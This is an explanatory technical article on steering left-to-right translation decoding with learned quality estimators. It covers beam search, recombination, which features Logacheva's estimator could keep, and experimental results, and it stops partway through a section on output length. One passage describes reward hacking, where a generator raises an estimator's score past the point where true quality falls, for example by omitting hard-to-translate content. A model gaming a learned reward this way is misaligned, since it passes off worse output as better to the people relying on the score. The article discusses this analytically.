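# Learned quality estimators as rewards during left-to-right generation: which features they can use, and what happens when generation is optimised against them

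## How text is generated from left to right and where a quality score can enter

Quality estimation means judging a machine's output without a correct answer to compare it with. Researchers developed it mainly for machine translation, where a quality estimator is a learned model that takes a source text and its translation and returns a score for the whole translation or a label for each word. *Human Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Logacheva, 2017) describes the everyday uses: telling readers how far to trust an online translation, and sparing professional translators drafts too poor to be worth correcting.

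A quality score can also guide generation. A system can favour higher-scoring text while it builds a sentence or when it chooses among finished ones, and a training procedure can do the same. The score is then a reward, a quantity that generation or training is meant to increase. But systems generate text from left to right, so an estimator used mid-sentence can score only the words produced so far. Estimators also make mistakes, so a system that is optimised strongly enough for high scores may produce bad text that scores well.

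### Beam search on one sentence

A neural translation system writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The prefix is the part written so far. The decoder is the procedure that builds the output, keeping some partial versions and discarding others. Each version it holds, finished or not, is a hypothesis. A word's left context is the output words before it, and its right context is the output words after it.

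Greedy decoding, the simplest method, takes the most probable token at each step. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use a toy vocabulary of "yes" and "ok" to show that this can miss the most probable sequence. "Yes" is the more probable first token, at 0.5 against 0.4 for "ok". But the best continuation of "yes" has a probability of only 0.4, while a second "ok" follows the first with probability 0.7. Greedy decoding therefore produces a sequence with probability 0.20 and misses "ok ok", which has probability 0.28. Checking every possible sequence would find the most probable one, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with length.

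Beam search is the usual compromise. At each step the decoder extends every hypothesis it holds with every token in the vocabulary, scores the results and keeps the best *k*. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the output "the green witch arrived" (in Spanish, *Llegó la bruja verde*), using invented probabilities and *k* set to two. The scores are logarithms of probabilities, so they are never above zero, and closer to zero is better. A sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

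| Step | Kept | Best of those dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the (−0.92); arrived (−1.6) | |
| 2 | the green (−1.6); the witch (−2.1) | arrived the (−2.3); arrived witch (−3.9) |
| 3 | the green witch (−2.1); the witch arrived (−2.2) | the green mage (−3.2); the witch who (−4.4) |
| 4 | the green witch arrived (−2.5); the witch arrived, end (−2.7) | the green witch came (−3.7); the witch arrived by (−3.8) |
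| 5 | the green witch arrived, end (−2.7) | the green witch arrived at (−4.8) |

Dropping hypotheses in this way is called pruning, and the decoder cannot recover a hypothesis once it is pruned. At step 2 it drops every sentence that begins with "arrived", by a margin of 0.2, before it has any information about how those sentences would end.

The finish is instructive too. "The witch arrived" has lost the witch's colour, yet its total is −2.74 against −2.70 for the full translation. Each extra token makes the sum worse, so raw totals favour short outputs, and decoders therefore often divide by the number of tokens:

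$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log P(y_i \mid y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1},x)$$

where *x* is the source and *t* the length of the output. That puts the full translation clearly ahead, at −0.54 against −0.69. It is a repair to the arithmetic, though, and nothing in the formula checks whether the translation is complete.

In real systems also, the more probable translation is not always the better one. A wider beam explores more hypotheses and so finds more probable translations, but *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports that quality peaked at beam widths of 30 to 50 in almost all cases and fell beyond that. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (Koneru, Huck and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why probability is a weak guide to quality. When a sentence could continue in several acceptable ways, the continuations have to share the probability between them, so each one's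 probability understates its quality. Quality scores do not have to sum to one, so every good continuation can have a high score. Searching for the most probable output is still the most widely used strategy in neural translation, according to *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (Tomani, Vilar and colleagues, 2023).

### The older method: phrases and weighted features

Much of the early work on steering generation with quality scores used phrase-based translation, the statistical method that dominated before neural networks. It translates short chains of words using a table of possible translations for each. *Open Source Statistical Machine Translation* (Koehn and Hoang, 2012) uses the German sentence *er geht ja nicht nach hause* as an example. The table lists options such as "he" or "it" for *er* and "goes", "go" or "is" for *geht*. The decoder starts from an empty hypothesis, picks an option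 for some part of the German, and keeps expanding and pruning hypotheses until one covers the whole sentence. One possible result is "he", "does not", "go", "home", where the decoder translates *ja nicht* before *geht*. It can therefore translate the German in any order, but it always builds the English from left to right.

The scoring is also different. A phrase-based system ranks hypotheses by a weighted sum of features:

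$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, h_i(e)$$

Each *h* measures one aspect of the hypothesis *e*, and each *λ* is its weight. The standard configuration of Moses, the open-source toolkit that Koehn and Hoang teach, has 14 features by Logacheva's count: four for translation probabilities, six for reordering, one for distortion (how far phrases move), one for the fluency of the output under a language model, and two that regulate the number of words and phrases. A tuning procedure sets the weights by repeatedly translating a held-out set of sentences and comparing the results with human translations. During the search, the decoder also adds a future cost, which estimates how hard the remaining source words will be to translate, and merges hypotheses whose differences cannot affect any later score (recombination).

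A quality estimator fits easily into this design as a fifteenth feature, with its weight set by tuning. A neural generator has no such list of features. It produces one probability per token from a network that takes the whole source and the whole prefix as input, so a separate quality score has to be combined with that probability outside the network.

### What a quality estimator predicts

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) illustrate the task in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* with the Italian sentence *Non parliamo italiano* and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" A sentence-level estimator gives the whole translation one score, 25% in their example, on a scale where human annotators use 0% for "broken" and 33% for "flawed".

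A word-level estimator labels each word OK or BAD. Its training labels usually come from post-edits, in which a translator corrects the machine's sentence and every word the translator changed counts as BAD. If the translator corrects the example to "We don't speak Italian", "I" and "Spanish" are BAD, while "don't" and "speak" are OK. The correction also gives a sentence-level label, HTER, which is the number of edits divided by the length of the sentence. Here, two edits in four words give an HTER of 0.5, ignoring punctuation.

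Post-edits are convenient because translators produce them in the course of their work, but labels can only attach to words that are present, so they miss omissions. If a translator corrects "the witch arrived" by inserting "green", the three original words all count as OK. The effort of correcting a sentence also differs from how bad the sentence is, and Logacheva cites research in which HTER correlated poorly with human ratings of quality. Error annotation is a more expensive alternative. Under the MQM scheme (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark each faulty stretch of text and grade its severity. A minor error generally counts as one point and a major error as five. Koneru and colleagues derived their labels for single tokens from such annotations.

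Human labels are worth paying for. Logacheva reports a 2004 comparison in which an estimator trained on 350 sentences with human labels outperformed one trained on 15,000 sentences labelled by automatic metrics. Human labels are also noisy, however. In a 2012 dataset, three post-editors rated each sentence from 1 to 5, and their ratings differed by two or more points on 168 sentences, 8% of the total.

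### Metrics, references and true quality

Most experiments in this field report results in evaluation metrics. Traditional metrics need a reference, which is a human translation of the same source. Some metrics count overlapping words by a fixed rule, while others are neural networks trained on human ratings.

| Metric | Learned? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | No | How many of the output's sequences of one to four words occur in the reference, with a penalty for short outputs |
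| METEOR | No | Matches between single words of the output and the reference, synonyms included, counted in both directions |
| COMET | Yes | A predicted human rating, from source, output and reference |
| BLEURT | Yes | A predicted human rating, from output and reference |
| MetricX | Yes | A predicted human score, from the output with the source, a reference or both |

A quality estimator is a learned metric that can score a translation without a reference. CometKiwi is the reference-free counterpart of COMET. Since its 2024 version, MetricX has used a single model to score translations with or without a reference, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025). The metrics' scales run in different directions. In reference-free use, MetricX-24 scores from 0 to 25 and lower is better, whereas xCOMET, a version of COMET that also marks the faulty stretches,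 scores from 0 to 1 and higher is better, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025). *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of translated memes, still used CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX-24 to score its translations, all without references.

How accurate quality estimators are depends on the task. WMT, the annual machine translation conference, tests metrics and estimators against human ratings. In the 2025 round, Lavie and colleagues found that large language models were best at telling which of two translation systems is better overall. On individual segments, three metrics that use a reference and were not trained on human ratings (YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore) ranked highest, ahead of trained metrics that had recently done well. The segment-level result is more worrying for steering, because a decoder has to choose between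 candidate translations of the same sentence without a reference.

All these scores are estimates of true quality, which researchers usually approximate by human judgement. Juraska and colleagues, who build MetricX at Google, still call human evaluation the most reliable method but say it is too slow and expensive for routine use. The difference between a score and true quality matters most once the score has helped to choose the output. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which relied on automatic metrics, warned that its ranking might favour systems that had used quality estimation to select their translations, and deferred to the later human evaluation.

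### Where the score can act

An estimator's score can act on finished outputs, in training, or inside the search.

A quality score can be applied to finished outputs without changing the decoder. In reranking, the decoder produces an N-best list, the complete candidates it ranks highest, and the extra score helps to choose among them. In the witch example, the list would hold two sentences with almost equal probability, and an estimator sensitive to the missing adjective would decide between them. A simple related method, best-of-n, generates n complete outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Koneru and colleagues mention two more elaborate schemes. One filters the list by estimated quality and then picks the candidate most similar to the others. In the other, a further model corrects the errors that the estimator flags. A separate estimator adds computation, which Tomani and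 colleagues tried to avoid by training the translation model to estimate the quality of its own output.

In training, the score changes the generator itself. Jurafsky and Martin note that an automatic metric can serve as the loss function, which training minimises, and an estimator's score can serve as a reward, which training maximises. Language model developers do something similar with a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score a language model's outputs. Like a quality estimator, it learns from human judgements and needs no reference answer.

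Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, means raising the estimated score past the point where true quality begins to fall. Up to that point both rise, and an experimenter who watches only the score will not notice when quality starts to drop. The word labels described above could allow this because they do not mark omissions. A generator rewarded for its share of OK words could in principle raise that share by leaving out whatever is hard to translate.

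Inside the search, the score applies to incomplete hypotheses and so influences which of them survive pruning. This is attractive because, as Logacheva's account of reranking shows, reordering the final list cannot recover translations that the estimator would have scored higher but the decoder has already pruned. Koneru and colleagues give an example from an English–German test set, in which a paragraph opens with "Department of Homeland Security", which should become *Ministerium für Innere Sicherheit*. At one step the five likeliest tokens included two correct beginnings, "Inn" and "Inner", but these split the probability between them and the wrong, lower-case "inn" ranked first. All 25 hypotheses in the beam began with an error. Even a perfect reranker could only have chosen among these faulty translations, whereas a score that modestly favoured the capital letter at that step could have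 kept a good translation in the beam.

Using a quality score during the search does not guarantee that the best translation is chosen, since a hypothesis that survives pruning may still end up ranked below a worse one. It also requires the estimator to score partial translations. The leading estimators were trained on complete translations, and Koneru and colleagues argue that these estimators' scores for partial ones are unreliable.

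## Why the estimator cannot see later words and may remember only a few earlier ones

Logacheva's estimator works word by word, so in principle a decoder could run it on an unfinished sentence. But before building it into Moses, she had to set two limits on what it could use during the search, which she describes in her 2017 thesis. It may not use any output word to the right of the word it is scoring, and it may use at most four output words to the left. Neither limit applies to the source sentence.

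The estimator cannot see later words in any system that writes from left to right. The four-word limit comes from how phrase-based decoders merge hypotheses to save space, so it does not apply to decoders that do not merge them, which include most neural ones.

### Later words

In *Phrase-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Logacheva and Specia (2015) give the example of a system that translates "My dear friend" into French as "Mon cher ami", which is right for a man. If the friend is a woman, a translator will correct this to "Ma chère amie", so a single mistake about the noun's gender produces three BAD labels. Logacheva and Specia used the example to argue for judging phrases as units, but it also shows a difficulty for left-to-right estimators. French possessives and adjectives agree with a noun that often comes after them, so the estimator must score "Mon" and "cher" before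 the decoder has chosen between "ami" and "amie".

Knowing the friend's sex would not be enough to judge whether "Mon" is correct, because that also depends on the next word. French uses "mon" before a feminine noun that begins with a vowel, so for a female friend "Mon" is correct if the next word is "amie" and wrong if it is "chère". The estimator cannot determine from any information about the source which of these the decoder will add.

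An estimator that uses only earlier words can still detect the mismatch between "Mon" and "chère" one step later, when it can mark "chère" as BAD. If the decoder adds up the word scores, the total barely depends on which of the two words is penalised. The delay is a bigger problem because the decoder prunes hypotheses at every step. If "Mon" scored slightly better than "Ma" at the start, the decoder may already have dropped every hypothesis that begins with "Ma", so it can no longer produce "Ma chère amie".

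Phrase-based translation reduces the problem slightly because the decoder adds whole phrases. If the phrase table contains "Ma chère amie" as one entry, the decoder adds all three words at once, and an estimator could use both left and right context within the phrase. But the last word of every new phrase still has no right context, and Logacheva removed all features that use it.

### The source sentence is exempt

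The source sentence is complete before the search starts. When Moses translates *er geht ja nicht nach hause* and adds "go" for *geht*, the estimator can use both *er* on the left and *ja* on the right, whether or not the decoder has translated them yet.

The memory limit does not apply to the source sentence, because all its hypotheses share it. The decoder stores it once, and consulting it does not make one hypothesis different from another. Hypotheses do differ in which source words they have translated and where in the source they last stopped, but the decoder has to record this anyway. It needs extra memory only when a feature depends on the link between an earlier output word and its source word. Logacheva's implementation stores those links for the previous phrase.

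### Recombination

A phrase-based decoder can build exponentially many hypotheses for one sentence. In the lecture slides *Decoding*, Koehn (2018) gives two ways to reduce the number. He labels pruning "risky" and recombination "risk-free".

His example has two hypotheses, one ending in "it does not" and the other in "he does not". Both have translated the same German words, with the same word translated last. The language model is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. If the decoder adds "go", the model uses only "does not" as context and gives "go" the same score in both cases. The same holds for any other continuation, so the decoder keeps the higher-scoring hypothesis and drops the other.

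The general argument is short. Let *g(h)* be the score of a hypothesis *h* so far, and let its state *s(h)* be all the information about *h* that can affect later scores. If a continuation *c* adds the score *f(s(h), c)*, the total is

$$\text{total}(h,c) = g(h) + f(s(h),c)$$

When two hypotheses have the same state, the second term is the same for both and cancels out:

$$\text{total}(h_1,c) - \text{total}(h_2,c) = g(h_1) - g(h_2)$$

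The difference does not depend on *c*, so a hypothesis that scores higher now will score higher by the same margin after every continuation. No completion of the lower-scoring hypothesis can therefore be the best translation.

Heafield, Kayser and Manning (2014), in *Faster Phrase-Based Decoding by Refining Feature State*, list what the state must contain: the source words translated so far, the recent output words that the language model needs, the last source position, and anything else that a feature needs. Standard decoders merge two hypotheses only if their entire states match, so a single feature that depends on many earlier words can prevent a merge, even if the other features depend on only a few.

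Suppose an output has ten positions with two possible words at each, and every version translates the same source words in the same order. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different histories. If no feature uses more than the four preceding words, all histories with the same last four words have the same state. There are 2⁴ = 16 such endings, each shared by 64 histories, and the decoder can keep only the best history for each ending without discarding the best-scoring output. With a five-word memory there are 32 endings, and each further word doubles the number. If the estimator uses the whole prefix, all 1,024 histories have different states and none can be merged.

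The growth is much faster with realistic numbers of options. Koehn's decoder keeps the 20 best translations of each source phrase. With 20 options at each position, a four-word memory allows up to 160,000 endings and a five-word memory up to 3.2 million.

A longer memory can harm the translation because the decoder has limited space. The decoder groups hypotheses into stacks by how many source words they have translated, and keeps only a fixed number in each stack. A stack of 100 has room for all 16 endings in the small example, but if the decoder had to treat the 1,024 histories separately, it would have to prune more than 900 of them based on their scores so far. Logacheva warns that this can lower translation quality dramatically, because the decoder discards promising hypotheses early.

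Heafield and colleagues measured the effect of stack size by translating 1,677 Chinese sentences into English with Moses. Stacks of 10 hypotheses gave a BLEU score of 12.9, stacks of 100 gave 14.2 and stacks of 10,000 gave 15.3. Processor time per sentence rose from 0.02 to 4.8 seconds. They did not vary the length of the memory, but a longer memory should have a similar effect to a smaller stack, since hypotheses that the decoder could otherwise have merged take up places in the stack.

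### When a feature looks five words back

Recombination is safe only if the state contains everything that can affect a later score. An invented example shows what happens otherwise. The German sentence *Die Schlüssel zum alten Haus sind weg* means "The keys to the old house are gone". *Schlüssel* has the same form in the singular and the plural, so a phrase table will offer both "key" and "keys". Suppose the decoder remembers four words, *sind* can only become "are", and a new feature checks whether the verb agrees with the noun five words before it. The scores are again logarithms.

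| | The key to the old house | The keys to the old house |
|---|---|---|
| Score after "house" | −4.0 | −4.3 |
| Adding "are" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Agreement feature | −1.0 | 0 |
| True total | −5.5 | −4.8 |

After "house", both hypotheses end in "to the old house" and have translated the same German words. The decoder merges them and drops the one with "keys", which scores 0.3 lower. It then adds "are" to the remaining hypothesis, and the agreement feature deducts one point for "key ... are". The dropped hypothesis would have scored 0.7 higher. By the derivation above, the two states were never equal, because the fifth word back ("key" or "keys") could still affect a score.

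The remedy is to extend the state to five words. If ordinary pruning removes neither hypothesis, the decoder then keeps both until it generates "are", and the correct one wins. But the longer state applies to every pair of hypotheses, including those in which the fifth word back makes no difference. A developer who adds a long-memory feature therefore has to choose between unsafe merging and less merging. In Moses, the developer declares this choice by using one of two interfaces, one for features that use information about the previous phrase and one for features that do not. Logacheva's estimator uses the first.

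### Why four words

The four-word context is a rule of thumb. Logacheva writes that there is no precise answer to how long the context may be. She bases the figure on 5-gram language models, which predict each word from the previous four and which researchers generally considered a good compromise. Heafield and colleagues had noted three years earlier that many translation systems used 5-gram models.

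Limiting the estimator to four earlier words makes sense in a system with a 5-gram language model, because the decoder already keeps the last four words of each hypothesis. An estimator that needs only those words adds nothing to the state and prevents no merges. The appropriate limit therefore depends on the rest of the system. With a trigram model, which needs only two earlier words, an estimator with a four-word memory would double the length of the stored context.

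Heafield and colleagues point out that a decoder with a 5-gram language model can sometimes store fewer than four previous words, because a model that has no entry for a long sequence of words falls back on a shorter one and ignores the rest. This lets the decoder merge hypotheses earlier. A feature that always depends on all four words would prevent some of those merges.

Logacheva's estimator hardly tested the limit on earlier words. The standard feature set she started from uses only one word of left context. Her decoder feature stores only the words of the previous phrase, with their features and their links to the source, and labels that phrase and the new one as a single sequence. The only features she lost were those that needed later words or took too long to compute.

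### Which features survived

The baseline word-level estimator in the thesis has 22 features. An extended version adds 26 more, of which six combine existing features and 20 describe syntax. The version for decoding has 15:

| Kind of feature | Number | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Output words | 2 | The word itself and the word before it |
| Source words | 3 | The source word that it translates, and that word's left and right neighbours |
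| Word type | 4 | Whether the output word is a stopword (a very common word such as "the"), a punctuation mark, a proper noun or a number |
| Part of speech | 2 | The grammatical class of the output word and of the source word |
| Combinations | 4 | The output word with the word before it, with its source word, and with both, and the two grammatical classes together |

Part-of-speech taggers normally use the surrounding sentence, which is unfinished during decoding. To provide part-of-speech features, Logacheva therefore tagged every word in the translation table, so that each option came with its tags when the decoder picked it.

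Several features had to be removed because they used information that did not exist yet, such as the next output word. The length of the output and its ratio to the length of the source are also unknown until the sentence ends. Logacheva removed all the syntactic features for the same reason. These record, for example, which word a given word depends on and the nearest related words on either side, which a program can work out reliably only from a whole sentence.

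Missing context explains the removal of only half of the 20 syntactic features. The other ten describe the source word, and the source sentence is complete. A program could analyse its syntax once, before decoding begins, and the decoder could look up the result.

Logacheva removed the baseline's seven language-model features for a different reason. They take too long to compute when the decoder has to do it millions of times, once for every hypothesis. Some of these features record the length of the longest chain of words around the current word that also occurs in a large body of text. Others record whether the language model contains a given chain of three words or has to fall back on shorter ones.

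Three of the seven features use output words to the right, so the estimator could not have used them anyway. Two use only left context, and the other two use only the source. Those four fit both context limits, and a faster implementation could have kept them. The two source features, like the source syntax, need computing only once per sentence. The 15-feature estimator is therefore weaker than the limits require, and its scores don't show the best that an estimator could do with left context alone.

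### How accuracy is measured

Logacheva reports accuracy as F1-mult, which builds on two more familiar quantities. Precision for the BAD label is the share of flagged words that really are BAD. Recall is the share of truly BAD words that the estimator flags. The F1-BAD score combines them:

$$F_{BAD} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1-OK is the same calculation for the OK label, and F1-mult is the product of the two scores.

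F1-mult, the product of F1-OK and F1-BAD, corrects a fault in F1-BAD, which was the main measure in the WMT word-level tasks until 2015. An estimator that flags every word has perfect recall and can score well on F1-BAD without giving any information. In the 2015 task, flagging everything scored 0.317 on F1-BAD, while the official baseline scored 0.168. An average of the two F1 scores weighted by word count has the opposite fault. Most words in a machine translation are OK, so the average mainly reflects F1-OK, and an estimator that flags almost nothing scores well. F1-mult is zero for any estimator that gives every word the same label.

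In *Metrics for Evaluation of Word-Level Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Logacheva, Lukasik and Specia (2016) compared six measures on the systems submitted in 2015 and on artificial labellings that should rank low. A labelling that flags every word ranked above four of the submitted systems under F1-BAD, but above none under F1-mult. F1-mult was also one of the two measures that needed the least data to detect small differences in the number of errors.

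### What the restrictions cost

The table gives the F1-mult scores for the two language pairs in Logacheva's decoding experiments. The English–German texts are about information technology and the German–English ones are pharmaceutical.

| Estimator | English–German | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| For decoding (15 features) | 0.309 | 0.289 |
| Baseline (22 features) | 0.324 | 0.351 |
| Extended (48 features, selected training data) | 0.390 | 0.424 |

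On English–German, the reduced estimator did only slightly worse than the baseline. F1-BAD fell from 0.368 to 0.349, while F1-OK rose slightly, from 0.879 to 0.884. The number of words labelled BAD fell from 6,668 (19.3% of all words) to 3,724 (10.7%), and Logacheva describes the reduced estimator as more "optimistic".

That fall is hard to reconcile with the F1 scores. Together, F1-BAD and F1-OK determine the number of flagged words plus the number of truly BAD words, as a share of all words:

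$$\frac{\text{flagged} + \text{truly BAD}}{\text{all words}} = \frac{2(1-F_{OK})}{2-F_{BAD}-F_{OK}}$$

This comes to 32.1% for the baseline and 30.2% for the reduced estimator. If both labelled the same test sentences, the number of truly BAD words was the same, so the shares of words they flagged should differ by about two percentage points. The reported shares differ by almost nine. Subtracting the reduced estimator's 10.7% from 30.2% leaves 19.5% for the truly BAD words, very close to the 19.3% that Logacheva reports as the share flagged by the baseline. Most likely, 6,668 is the number of truly BAD words in the test set, and the baseline flagged about 4,400.

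On that reading, the baseline found only about 30% of the errors, and removing features lowered that to about 27%. Roughly half of the words that the reduced estimator flagged were BAD. For comparison, the winning system in the 2016 WMT task scored 0.495 on the same English–German data.

The comparison with the baseline also understates how much the removed features contributed. The reduced estimator has 11 of the baseline's 22 features, but it has four feature combinations that the baseline lacks. Adding six combinations to the baseline raised its English–German score from 0.324 to 0.340. Adding the syntactic features as well raised it to 0.371, and training only on the 8,000 sentences with the most errors raised it to 0.390. So part of the gap between 0.309 and 0.390 comes from the choice of training data, not from context.

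The German–English figures are less certain. In the table, the reduced estimator scores 0.062 below the baseline, but elsewhere in the thesis the baseline features score only 0.298 on the German–English test set, which would reduce the loss to 0.009. Syntax also seems to matter less for this pair. When Logacheva added the syntactic features to the combinations, the score rose from 0.351 to 0.383 on the development set but barely changed on the test set, from 0.336 to 0.335.

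None of these comparisons isolates the value of the words to the right. Logacheva, Blain and Specia (2016), in *USFD's Phrase-level Quality Estimation Systems*, came closer with an estimator that labels whole phrases in finished translations. Its original features described each phrase without its surroundings. They added the neighbouring words on both sides, their parts of speech, and language-model features for word sequences that cross the phrase's borders. With the same training algorithm, F1-mult on the development set rose from 0.329 to 0.357. Some of that gain must come from the left-hand context, which a decoder also has, and some from two or three added features that do not concern the neighbours. The result suggests that, for estimators of this kind, losing the right-hand context lowers F1-mult by hundredths of a point rather than tenths.

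### Training on unfinished sentences

Removing features is not enough, because the model itself can also depend on complete sentences. Logacheva's estimators are conditional random fields (CRFs), which label all the words of a sequence together, so each label can influence the others. She illustrates the risk with the Spanish sentence *mi gato es muy guapo* ("my cat is very handsome"). If the decoder has only reached *mi gato es*, a model trained on complete sentences might treat the abrupt ending as a sign that *es* is wrong. Because the labels are linked, this could also make the model more likely to label *gato* and *mi* as errors.

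The obvious remedy is to include unfinished sentences in the training data. Logacheva, Hokamp and Specia (2015), in *Data Enhancement and Selection Strategies for the Word-level Quality Estimation*, tried this on the English–Spanish data of the 2015 WMT task. They added all the prefixes of each training sentence, so a ten-word sentence gave nine new examples. They also split the test sentences into prefixes and took each word's label from the prefix ending in that word, so that no later words were available, as during decoding.

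Training on prefixes raised F1-BAD from 0.170 to 0.238 on complete test sentences, and to 0.251 on prefixes. Duplicating the complete sentences instead gave no gain, which suggested that the unfinished sentences themselves were useful. However, a simpler method, training on only the 2,000 sentences with the most errors, raised F1-BAD to about 0.37, and adding prefixes brought no further improvement.

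In her thesis, Logacheva repeated the experiment with different software and two training algorithms, L-BFGS and passive-aggressive. The scores are again F1-BAD:

| Training data | L-BFGS, complete test sentences | L-BFGS, prefixes | Passive-aggressive, complete test sentences | Passive-aggressive, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sentences | 0.129 | 0.205 | 0.283 | 0.304 |
| With all prefixes added | 0.237 | 0.238 | 0.275 | 0.258 |
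| Three-word pieces | 0.216 | 0.201 | 0.257 | 0.254 |
| Complete sentences, one copy per word | 0.246 | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.299 |

With L-BFGS, training on prefixes helped, but training on extra copies of the complete sentences helped more, so the earlier gain probably had little to do with the prefixes being incomplete. With the passive-aggressive algorithm, which was better from the start, training on prefixes lowered the score more on prefixes (from 0.304 to 0.258) than on complete sentences (from 0.283 to 0.275). Logacheva concluded that an ordinary estimator can label unfinished sentences as well as finished ones, as long as it does not use context to the right. Her decoder feature, built on that basis, gave a small improvement in one of the two translation systems she tried.

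The conclusion about prefix training seems sound, since the better algorithm gained nothing from it. The claim that ordinary estimators cope well with prefixes has weaker support because it rests on F1-BAD, which rises when an underconfident estimator simply flags more words. If the model did treat an abrupt ending as suspicious, as Logacheva feared, it would flag more last words, and its score on prefixes could rise as a result. F1-mult would have revealed this effect, but she reported only F1-BAD for this experiment. Every score in the table is also below 0.317, the score for flagging every word in that year's test set.

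The standard feature set for the 2015 task includes the next output word. In her account of the experiment, Logacheva does not say whether she recomputed the features after cutting the sentences. If she did not, the model could still have used the word that was supposed to be missing.

The F1-mult scores of the 15-feature estimator do not fill this gap. The baseline's 0.324 was measured on complete test sentences, and Logacheva presumably tested the reduced estimator the same way. In a complete sentence, the labels of later words can influence those of earlier words through the CRF, even when no feature uses the words to the right. During decoding, only labels up to the end of the newest phrase can have this influence, so the estimator may well score lower than 0.309.

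## What happened when quality scores guided phrase-based translation

When Logacheva added her 15-feature estimator to Moses, BLEU rose by 0.4 points in one translation system and fell by 0.6 in another. Researchers in Grenoble got a larger gain by letting the decoder finish, scoring the words of its complete translations, and using those scores in a second search.

### The estimator as a decoder feature

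Whenever the decoder adds a phrase to a hypothesis, Logacheva's feature runs the estimator and adds up the word scores. She tried scoring each word by the estimated probability that it is OK, and by a label, 1 for OK and 0 for BAD, set by applying a threshold, usually 0.5, to the same probability. With labels, a word with a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99.

The English–German system was trained on 3.4 million sentence pairs and the German–English system on 1.8 million. Logacheva tuned the new feature's weight together with those of the other features, then translated about 2,000 test sentences in each direction.

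| System | BLEU | METEOR | Average length in words | Weight of the quality feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, no quality feature | 26.3 | 45.2 | 18.64 | |
| English–German, probabilities | 26.7 | 45.5 | 18.48 | 0.32 |
| English–German, labels | 23.0 | 41.7 | 18.64 | 0.09 |
| German–English, no quality feature | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.2 | |
| German–English, probabilities | 62.3 | 46.0 | 26.2 | 0.048 |
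| German–English, labels | 62.3 | 46.0 | 26.2 | 0.002 |

The feature also made decoding about 20 times slower. The average time per sentence rose from 0.9 to 17.7 seconds, even though Logacheva had rewritten the feature extraction in C++ for speed. At that rate, translating 2,000 sentences takes almost ten hours instead of half an hour, and tuning requires translating a set of that size repeatedly. She expected that better code could reduce the time.

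### How much of the change came from the estimator

The gain from probabilities on English–German is statistically significant, and both metrics rose, but Logacheva got much of it without an estimator. Reranking the baseline's own candidates with retuned weights for the existing features raised BLEU from 26.3 to 26.5 and METEOR from 45.2 to 45.6. With the estimator, BLEU was 0.2 points higher than this and METEOR very slightly lower.

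The fall to 23.0 with labels is harder to explain, because tuning could have avoided it by setting the feature's weight to zero. Logacheva concluded that labels are too coarse to separate similar translations, and that the estimator's mistakes do more damage when every word counts as fully right or fully wrong. She also took the labels' lower weight, 0.09 against 0.32 for probabilities, as a sign that they are less reliable. But the weights are not directly comparable, because label sums vary more from sentence to sentence than probability sums do and so need a smaller weight to have the same influence.

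Her other results do not fit the explanation well. In one reranking experiment, the estimator alone chose among up to 100 finished candidates for each sentence. Labels did better than probabilities there with all four of the word-level and phrase-level estimators she tried, by 24.9 BLEU to 24.1 in the best case. (The baseline in that experiment scored 25.4, so neither kind of score was good enough to replace the decoder's own.)

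A poor tuning run probably caused part of the fall. When Logacheva set the label feature's weight to 0.1 and left the other weights unchanged, BLEU was 24.2. When tuning gave the feature almost the same weight but also changed the others, BLEU was 23.0. In the reranking experiments she found her tuning algorithm unstable, so she ran it ten times and pooled the outputs, but she reports only one result for each decoder.

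Tuning is also the more likely cause of the German–English loss. With a weight of 0.002, the labels of a 26-word sentence can add at most 0.05 to its score, yet BLEU fell by 0.6 points, as it did with probabilities. In the reranking experiments for this language pair, newly tuned weights lowered BLEU from 63.9 to 61.8 even without a quality feature. The German–English results therefore show that tuning gave the estimator little weight, but they are weak evidence that the estimator made translations worse.

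Logacheva thinks the German–English system didn't benefit because it was already very good, which she attributes to repetitive pharmaceutical text. It did have less room to improve, since choosing the candidate with the highest BLEU from each list would have raised its score by 3.7 points, compared with 9.6 for English–German. But the two experiments also differ in language direction, subject matter and the accuracy of the estimator, which was slightly lower for German–English, and two systems are too few to separate these causes.

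Related work gives mixed support for the idea that weak systems benefit more. Marie and Max (2014), in *Confidence-based Rewriting of Machine Translation Output*, improved finished translations by replacing, splitting or merging phrases whenever this raised the score given by a richer scoring function. On English–French medical text, BLEU rose by 8.6 points over the original Moses output for the hardest quarter of sentences, but by only 1.3 for the easiest. But they defined difficulty by the BLEU score of that same output, so some sentences will have counted as hard by chance and would tend to improve with any new translation. Whole systems showed the opposite pattern. Their medical system started at 38.3 BLEU and gained 5.4 points, while a weaker system for translating talks started at 32.3 and gained 1.4.

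### Why summed word scores produce longer translations

The experiment with fixed weights shows a side effect that tuning mostly hides. Logacheva took weights tuned without the estimator, gave the quality feature a weight of 0.1, and translated the English–German test set. She then retuned all the weights on finished candidates and used the new weights to rerank the output.

| English–German | BLEU | METEOR | Average length in words |
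|---|---|---|---|
| No quality feature | 26.3 | 45.2 | 18.64 |
| Probabilities, weight 0.1 | 25.1 | 45.8 | 19.76 |
| Labels, weight 0.1 | 24.2 | 45.9 | 20.43 |
| Probabilities, then reranking | 25.3 | 46.2 | 19.77 |
| Labels, then reranking | 26.1 | 45.5 | 18.8 |

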